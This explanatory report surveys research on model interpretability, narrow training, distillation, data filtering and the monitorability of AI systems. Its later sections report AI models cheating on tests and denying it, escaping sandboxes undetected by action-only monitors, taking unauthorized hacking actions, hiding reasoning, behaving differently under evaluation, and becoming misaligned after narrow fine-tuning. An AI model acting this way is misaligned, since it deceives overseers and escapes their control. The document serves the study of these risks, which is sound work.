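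Two other designs give weaker support. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), tighter constraints on the architecture produced more specialized attention heads. In 48% of cases, one head found the word a pronoun referred to, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the ordinary version. The company Guide Labs went further with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model's last stage adds up contributions from labeled concepts, chosen from a library of more than 33,000, and from an unlabeled remainder. Users can see which concepts contributed to an output and strengthen or suppress them.

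Madsen and colleagues report that their interpretability scores improved as they increased training computation a thousandfold. They chose these scores themselves, and some measure what the training rewards, such as predicting the concept labels accurately. The results are evidence that the method works on larger models, but not that ordinary models become easier to interpret as they grow. The concept stage contains only 4% of the parameters. Most of the rest belong to a transformer that determines which concepts apply, and the list of concepts doesn't show how it does so.

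### Size and generality in vision models

Studies of image models have tested whether people can understand what a network responds to. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked them to guess which of two new images would activate it strongly. Across nine models, the study found no effect of model size or dataset size on their accuracy.

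In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60% for one model and 54% for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. In the original study, the first model had seemed slightly more interpretable, with 83% against 80%. When these baseline scores are subtracted, the second model appears more interpretable.

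The new test asked participants to click on the part of an image that would activate a feature, or to describe the feature in words. The analysis covered responses from 377 people about six models. Two of the models had learned from labeled images. Participants' clicks scored 86 for the larger one and 80 for the smaller, where 50 is chance. Descriptions were about equally plausible for both. The other four were general-purpose vision models, which scored between 71 and 80. All four were less interpretable than the labeled-image model of the same size, and their performance on other tasks didn't explain the difference.

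This is some of the best evidence that narrower training can make a model easier to interpret without making it smaller. However, it comes from only six models, and all the test images came from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, which may have favored models trained on labels. Features confined to a small part of an image were easier to understand. DINOv3, a general model whose training encouraged such features, did better at the clicking task than the similar DINOv2. Participants were most confident about DINOv2 even though they were worst at locating its features, so people's sense that they understand a model is not a reliable measure of whether they do.

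### Narrowing the data used for explanations

Researchers can also leave a general model as it is and narrow the data they use to explain it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders only on a language model's activity while it processed medical text. These autoencoders reproduced that activity more accurately than ones trained on broad text, and their features corresponded better to clinical concepts. An autoencoder can learn only a limited number of features, and one trained on broad text has to use some of them for subjects unrelated to medicine, such as poetry and computer code.

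*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained autoencoders on models that match medical questions to relevant documents. The resulting features remained interpretable on five other medical collections, whether the underlying model was general or medical. A hospital might therefore get clearer explanations for its own kind of text without buying a specialized model.

But a medical dictionary describes the model's behavior only on medical text. The model keeps its other abilities, and an autoencoder trained only on medical text may have no features for them. If a patient's message contains hidden instructions, for example, the model might follow them while the medical features show nothing unusual. A model that had never learned to follow instructions wouldn't follow them.

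An inspector can use a model's size to estimate roughly how many components a full trace will contain, but not whether those components will make sense. Sparse training and the choice of activation function predict interpretability better, at least in small models. The evidence for grouped-query attention is weaker because nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the rest of the training. Narrowing the domain also helps, but if only the explanation is limited to that domain, the inspector still has to oversee a general model.

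## Making a narrow model: training from scratch, pruning and fine-tuning

A model sold for one job may still be a general model, depending on how its developers made it. They can train a new network only on data from the job. They can prune a general model, which means deleting neurons or other parts that seem unnecessary for the job. They can distill a general model by training a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. Or they can fine-tune a general model, which leaves all its parts in place. Only training a new network on data from the job ensures that the model never learned anything else, but most developers choose fine-tuning.

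### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and colleagues tested when training from scratch works, using an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. In the main experiment, each input has four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit is assigned four of the task bits, which the network must learn from examples. If only one control bit is on, the right answer is the parity of its four task bits, and if all four are on, it is the parity of all 16 assigned bits.

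This composite task is much easier for a network that has learned the four simple tasks, because it can compute the four groups' parities in one layer and combine them in the next. Suppose the groups contain 1, 2, 3 and 0 ones. Their parities are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the parity of those four values is 0. This matches the parity of all 16 bits, which contain six ones in total.

Learning the composite task directly is hard because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 relevant bits predicts their parity no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four.

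Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 learned the composite task, typically in the first 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on composite examples alone, and none learned the task within two billion. The successful networks had two hidden layers. Of 40 networks with one hidden layer, only 19 learned the composite task from the mixed data, and they took longer.

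If real skills depend on one another like this, developers may have to train broadly to get a good narrow model. But Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it's unclear how strong the effect is elsewhere. Developers already train narrow models from scratch in many domains. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

### Cutting a general model down

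Developers who need broad training can still try to remove the unwanted skills afterwards. This would be simple if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether skills are separated this way, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, then tried to keep one composite task and delete the other. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on the wanted task, and deleted the neurons that changed it least.

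Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly, although 1,000 steps of further training could restore it in a fairly small network. In many cases, a little training could also restore some ability on the unwanted task, because the two tasks shared neurons. Ordinary training does not favor keeping a network's skills separate, and superposition can spread them further. The amount of overlap varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting point.

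Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks further on the wanted task with a group-sparsity penalty, which adds a multiple of

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²)

to the training error. Each group g contains one neuron's bias and all the weights θ_i into and out of it. A neuron with just two weights, 3 and 4, would contribute √(9 + 16) = 5. Halving both weights halves the contribution, so the penalty pulls on a neuron just as hard when its weights are small as when they are large. A neuron that does little for the wanted task therefore shrinks all the way to zero. After this training, the researchers could prune the networks more heavily, and they could no longer recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

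On more natural tasks, pruning was the most efficient way to make a small specialist. One task was to classify handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons produced smaller networks than distillation or training from scratch did with the same amount of data. The other methods couldn't consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. Michaud and colleagues also made a language model specialized in Python code by pruning a billion-parameter model and then training it further on Python. This took much less data than distilling or training a new model of the same size.

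Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on the narrow task, so these two experiments don't show that the models had lost their other skills. After some further training, deleting random parts of the language model worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the method isn't selective. If there are no separate "Python neurons" to keep, a smaller model may just be a weaker general one. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models regain pruned or deliberately unlearned skills with little training.

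### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to the job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on examples of insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the resulting model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of such responses was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

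Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with otherwise identical ones fine-tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning itself. In one test, the models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them. A model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship," while its counterpart trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

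GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. In most of the affected runs, the model learned to write insecure code before its other behavior got worse. Stopping training early avoided the problem in five of seven runs while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

This seems to favor small models, but the protection depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned on their test, and stopping training early now helped only with a large loss of performance on the task. This is partly because the test includes questions about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues,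 2026) also found misalignment spreading across subjects in models with only 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Askin and colleagues trained models on harmful examples of one task in one subject, such as medical advice, and tested them on four tasks in three subjects. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in a different subject than to a different task in the same subject. Financial advice would therefore be a more revealing test than medical summaries for a model trained to give bad medical advice.

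One popular explanation for emergent misalignment is that narrow training activates a general "evil persona" that the model had already learned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) found features inside models that seem to correspond to such personas and can turn the misaligned behavior up or down. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues instead that the model generalizes predictably from its training data. Li, Dai and colleagues recorded the model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning and measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. The closer a test prompt was to that average, the more evil the answers became after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and how evil the answers became averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

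Their other experiments are harder to reconcile with a single persona. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as by turning medical advice into code with the same content, cut misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues also extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. But distance from the training data may not be the whole explanation. For three of the four datasets, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

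Other results from 2026 also suggest that the details of the training data matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported that a few good examples at first appeared to fix misaligned models almost immediately. The effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. An overseer who knows what a specialized model was trained on can therefore make a reasonable guess about where to look for problems, but shouldn't assume that a quick fix will last.

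### Traits inherited from a teacher

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to owls. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers, and this student named owls as its favorite animal more often. In other experiments, students inherited misalignment from their teachers through numbers, code and written reasoning.

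They also proved a theorem that explains why it can happen when the two models start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes with each parameter. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and d is

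d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student toward the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. It doesn't follow that every trait will be noticeable in the student, and the argument doesn't cover models with different starting weights.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has nearly 17 million weights, while the two thin matrices might have 65,536 between them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the thin matrices were of intermediate size and disappeared when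 they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. With the same opening instruction in training and testing, one student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. Without the instruction, the figure was 13%, compared with 9% before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect without LoRA in a model with 160 million parameters. It also found a much weaker effect between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture.

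| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The controls were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and the gain is in the probability of naming the chosen animal. A company that distills a small specialist from a much larger model falls under one of the last two rows, so it faces less risk than one that trains a copy of the teacher.

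Inspecting the training text doesn't remove the risk. Askin and colleagues tested on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher only scores each token. Students still inherited misalignment, and more strongly than when they were trained on text the teacher generated. The choice of data affected how much misalignment they inherited, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks were worst affected. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the teacher was safe as well as what data the student was trained on.

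### Finding out what training changed

Narrow fine-tuning also makes some inspection easier, because it can leave traces throughout the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations. They converted this average difference into related words. They also added it to the model's activations as it wrote, to exaggerate the effect of the fine-tuning. A model trained on false facts about baking then answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

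An AI agent that received these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. But the traces were strong partly because all the training examples shared a theme, so the model could reduce its error by always favoring that theme. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and broad training for chat left few or none. The method works best on specialized models trained only on narrow data.

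*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token. It subtracts the original model's scores from the fine-tuned model's at many points in ordinary text, then counts which tokens' scores rise most often. This revealed the purpose of the training better than Minder and colleagues' method, even when the data was mixed with two unrelated texts for each training example. In models with many implanted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a related method that recovers exact names and numbers from implanted facts.

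Inspectors can also look for an inherited trait without knowing what it is. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) have one teacher generate several datasets for different tasks, and fine-tune a separate copy of the student's original model on each. A trait should change the weights by about the same amount every time, while the changes from task skills should vary. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The average is larger for the skill, at 6 compared with 1 for the trait. But dividing each average by its variance, which is 0.02 for the trait and about 10.7 for the skill, gives 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

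The inspector then amplifies the resulting direction and reads what the model writes. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way and suppressed them with almost no effect on task performance. But their method always produces some direction, so a person still has to judge whether it represents a trait. It also needs several datasets from the same teacher, which a buyer is unlikely to have. The other comparisons require access to the original model.

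### Keeping a skill out from the beginning

Filtering the pretraining data, the broad text a language model first learns from, is a compromise between training narrowly and removing skills later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and military applications. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining data. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

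Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subject without making them worse at unrelated ones. The filtered models also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas a few hundred steps of retraining can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. But the models could still read and apply the information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood attacks that combined retraining with documents supplied in the prompt.

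Removing whole documents also misses material scattered through harmless ones. GPT-2 learned some French from the occasional French phrases in its English training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An unfiltered model could have predicted medical text equally well with 1/7,000 of the training computation. This difference in computation was greater for larger models.

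Marosi and Antal found that larger gaps can still be easy to close. They trained chess models without teaching them how to reply when the king is in check. One gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But it had learned much of what it needed from the rest of the game. Among the legal replies, its top choice matched the move actually played almost as often as the fully trained model's did.

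When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training material, the chess models reached the required level with less than 1% of the data they would have needed from scratch, or 3% to 8% counting a short warm-up on other positions. Learning an equally difficult but artificial rule took 2.4 to 16 times as much data, so the models weren't simply fast learners. They needed less data to catch up as they improved at everything else. A 7-billion-parameter language model regained a withheld programming language in the same way.

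These findings are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues. The 300 million tokens in their attack are about 0.05% of their models' original training data. Marosi and Antal note that Rathi and Radford's models recovered fully with less than 0.2% of their original training tokens, and that the share was lower for larger models. Filtering therefore seems to be a good defense against someone with little data or computing power, but a weaker one against a determined developer.

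### What to ask about a specialist

A hospital buying a model to answer patients' messages should ask which general model it came from, and whether an independent inspector can access both versions. If the vendor distilled it, the hospital needs to know which model was the teacher and what tests that model passed. If the vendor says it removed unwanted skills, it should be able to report how much retraining brings them back, because a low score before any retraining isn't enough to show that they're gone.

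The hospital should also ask what the training data contained and what the vendor filtered out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards, which developers publish to describe their models, often omit how much data the developers filtered. The hospital's tests should include requests for advice on money or sports in the same format as the medical questions, since the effects of narrow training are likely to spread to such requests. The hospital also needs to know whether the model can search for documents and who is allowed to retrain it, because searching or retraining could restore abilities the vendor removed. It should repeat the tests whenever the vendor fine-tunes the model again.

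## Supervising behaviour and reasoning in smaller and larger models

Once a hospital has installed a model, the people who supervise it usually rely on its inputs, outputs and actions rather than its weights. With many language models, they can also read the text the model writes before answering. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A collision-avoidance network outputs only a turn advisory. A language model may write out its reasoning, which could make it easier to supervise than a much narrower system if the text includes the reasoning that matters.

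### Reasoning with and without writing

A typical language model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a supervisor can read them too. Weaker models can do less before each token, so they have to write more.

AISI measured how hard a math problem models can solve without writing any working, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested solved problems of about six minutes at most. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening,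 some faster than AISI had expected.

The ability seems to come largely from pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the n tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model's perplexity is 4 if it gives every correct token a probability of ¼, and 2 if it gives each a probability of ½. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing out steps. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected more evidence of this and asked all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

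Larger models usually have lower perplexity, so these results favor small ones. But OpenAI also found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers several times. This adds computation without adding parameters, so a small looped model could leave more of its reasoning unwritten than its parameter count suggests.

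Astra's release in September 2026 made this a public argument. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file this information with the EU's AI Office.

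### When models mention what influenced them

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, examined what models choose to write as well as their ability to solve problems silently. He gave 11 models from six families difficult multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints named that answer outright, while complex ones required the model to work it out. For example, one complex hint gave the answer as the letter at position (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

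Every model sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it. After subtracting how often the model picked that answer anyway, the rate ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and another open model to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the rate was at most 5 points. When models used a complex hint, they worked it out in writing, where a monitor could see it.

Dhoot then measured how much each model needed the writing by comparing its accuracy at decoding hints with and without it. Nearly every model decoded nearly every hint when it could write. Without writing, most failed at multiplying long numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. Two open models, OLMo 3 32B and gpt-oss-120b, could decode almost no hints without writing. gpt-oss-120b has nearly four times as many parameters as OLMo 3 32B, so the need to write doesn't simply track parameter count.

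For every combination of model and task, the models also concealed the hint's influence less than 30% of the time, including on hints they could decode silently and so could have hidden. This openness helps supervisors, but Dhoot warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor. A model that can't do the task silently would still have to write something down, although the writing might not stay legible.

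Written reasoning would also be less useful if models could control it at will. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. In two families of open models, the larger versions did somewhat better, though the gains tapered off. Longer reasoning made models worse at following the instruction.

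Both effects favor a small model that reasons at length over a large one that reasons briefly. However, OpenAI varied size and length separately, so the experiment doesn't settle how two equally capable models would compare. Avoiding capital letters is also only a stand-in for hiding a plan.

The effect of later training is less clear. In the same experiment, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model became more than ten times worse at controlling its reasoning during reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. But OpenAI's November 2026 study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when asked, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave out content without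 being told to.

### Monitors that see only actions

A supervisor who can't rely on a model's written reasoning can still watch what it does. AISI tested this by telling models to try to escape simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, according to 凤凰网. For earlier models the figure was under 15%.

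These figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, undetected escapes made up about 16% of its runs there (45% of the remaining 36%). AISI also used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Less capable models are easier to contain in this test, but an operator can get much of the same benefit by giving a model of any size fewer tools.

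### Recognizing a test

Most of what buyers know about a model comes from tests, which are informative only if the model behaves the same way in use. A model that detects that it is being tested might behave differently. If small models can't tell tests from real use, their test results should be more trustworthy.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models' ability to tell tests from real use grows with size along a steady curve, a power law, which would allow forecasts for future models. It compared the internal activity of 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, on test prompts and prompts from real use. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, objects that the earlier study typically had only one or two sizes from each family, which can hide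 what happens within a family. He measured 11 models in two ways. He used a detector built from the model's internal activity, for which a score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and he asked the model whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, where guessing is right half the time.

| Model | Parameters | Internal detector | Right when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
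| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |

In Gemma 2, recognition gets worse with size on both measures. Qwen 2.5 shows no steady trend. One of the smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B, has the strongest internal signal, but when asked, it did no better than guessing and gave a usable answer only 60% of the time. A small model can therefore contain information that doesn't show up in its answers. This doesn't establish whether the information affects the model's behavior, since a detector can pick up a signal that the model never uses.

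Model size had a small effect in a larger comparison. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open models distinguish test conversations from real ones. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance. Models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to 0.5. The best, Qwen3 14B, scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 on average. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 at the same size.

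Much of this apparent recognition comes from sensitivity to format. Test questions often look like exam questions, so Nayan and colleagues also used prompts whose format didn't reveal their purpose, and the best score fell to 0.62. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.68 to 0.51 because it had classified anything in exam format as a test. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B was among the best at spotting test conversations in this study, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was the weakest of its family on Manek's questions.

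Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain their verdicts on whether a prompt was a test or real use. In the three models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details, such as made-up websites. In the two largest, with about 12 to 14 billion parameters, around 60% did, and about 35% referred to the purpose of the prompt or to a benchmark the model remembered. A stated reason may not be the real one, but when the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove the telltale wording, the smaller models changed their verdict from "test" to "real use" on 47% to 60% of prompts, and the larger ones on 39% to 48%. Testers can apparently use simpler changes to make a test look realistic to a small model than to a larger one.

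AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网. A very small model may be less able to detect monitoring, but the comparisons above give little reason to trust a 3-billion-parameter model's test results more than a 30-billion-parameter model's.

A model that is poor at recognizing tests may still behave differently in them than in real use. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, but with only 13% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response. Telling them that the situation was real lowered the rate by about as much, to 12%, so the models may have become more cautious because the prompt drew attention to the stakes. An announced test would still have made them look safer than they were on the plain requests.

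### Errors and misconduct at different sizes

Ease of supervision is worth less if a model gives its supervisors more to catch. Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is consistent error, and variance is inconsistency. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 4 and so is its mean squared error. A supervisor who asks each question twice will see the second model contradict itself half the time, but never the first. But a supervisor who discovers the first model's mistake can correct it by subtracting 2.

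*The Hot Mess of AI* found that variance came to dominate the error in an artificial task as models grew. A larger model could still have less bias and less variance, since the finding is about their shares of the error. If real tasks follow the same pattern, a small model's mistakes will be more repeatable. Testers who know the right answers would find these mistakes more easily, but comparing the model's repeated answers in use would reveal less.

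Misconduct is a different problem from error. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. Most denied it when asked. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model being tested kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

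The test included only frontier models, so those results don't show that smaller ones behave better, and small models misbehave too. When Nayan and colleagues varied how they introduced harmful requests, one version raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. They describe the models that reacted this way as lightly aligned, meaning they had little safety training, so their size may not be the reason. Fine-tuning such a model for a single job wouldn't necessarily make it more dependable, since narrow training can change unrelated behaviour even in models of modest size.

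Newer models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized hacking actions more often than two older OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such actions. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, but AISI's simulations show that any improvement in safety isn't uniform.

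### Checking the output instead of the model

For some tasks, supervisors can check a model's work without understanding the model or trusting its behavior. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. The result is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician, a tiny specialized network or a frontier model that had cheated on other tasks.

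People can accept a theorem that a model proved this way without explaining the model's circuits or reading its reasoning. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. They can do both by reading definitions, which is far less work than inspecting a large network.

A good check can also make an unreliable model usable. If a model's attempts are independent and 20% of them are right, it will need five attempts on average to produce an answer that passes. The extra attempts take computing time, but the check stops the wrong answers from reaching the user. A small model could therefore suit a task with a complete check that is easy to run, provided it gets the answer right often enough. A large model would be just as safe to use for that task.

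Many tasks allow only part of the work to be checked, or allow it too late.

| Task | What people can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended question |
| Factoring a large number | Whether the factors multiply to the right result | Whether each factor is prime, which needs a separate test |
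| Scheduling nurses | Whether every shift has enough staff and nobody is in two places | Whether a better schedule exists |
| Writing software | Whether the program passes a set of tests | What it does on other inputs |
| Forecasting the weather | The forecast's accuracy, once the day has passed | Whether to rely on it beforehand |
| Reading an X-ray | Agreement with a second doctor or a later biopsy | Whether the reading is right at the time of treatment |
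| Predicting reoffending | What released people went on to do | What people kept in custody would have done |

Reading X-rays is as narrow a task as factoring numbers, and predicting reoffending is narrower than writing software. Factoring is easy to check because a correct answer comes with evidence that a simple program can test. A formal specification doesn't make a task easy to check if testing an answer against it takes too long. For example, a scheduler may have a precise definition of the best schedule but no quick way to confirm that no schedule is better than the one proposed.

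A model can also exploit an incomplete check. If a programming agent has to pass 20 tests, it could write code that handles only those 20 cases. Supervisors can reduce this risk by hiding some tests from the agent and formally proving the code's most important properties. They also need to finish checking before the output takes effect. A manager can correct a wrong schedule before anyone follows it, but reviewing an email after a model has sent it is too late to stop it.

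## The record of specialized systems in use

Hospitals, Go players, taxi passengers and weather forecasters already rely on AI systems that do one job. Their experience shows how people find faults in such systems and how long that takes.

### Sepsis alerts

The first version of Epic's sepsis predictor was a simple model. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes it as a penalized logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk score. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

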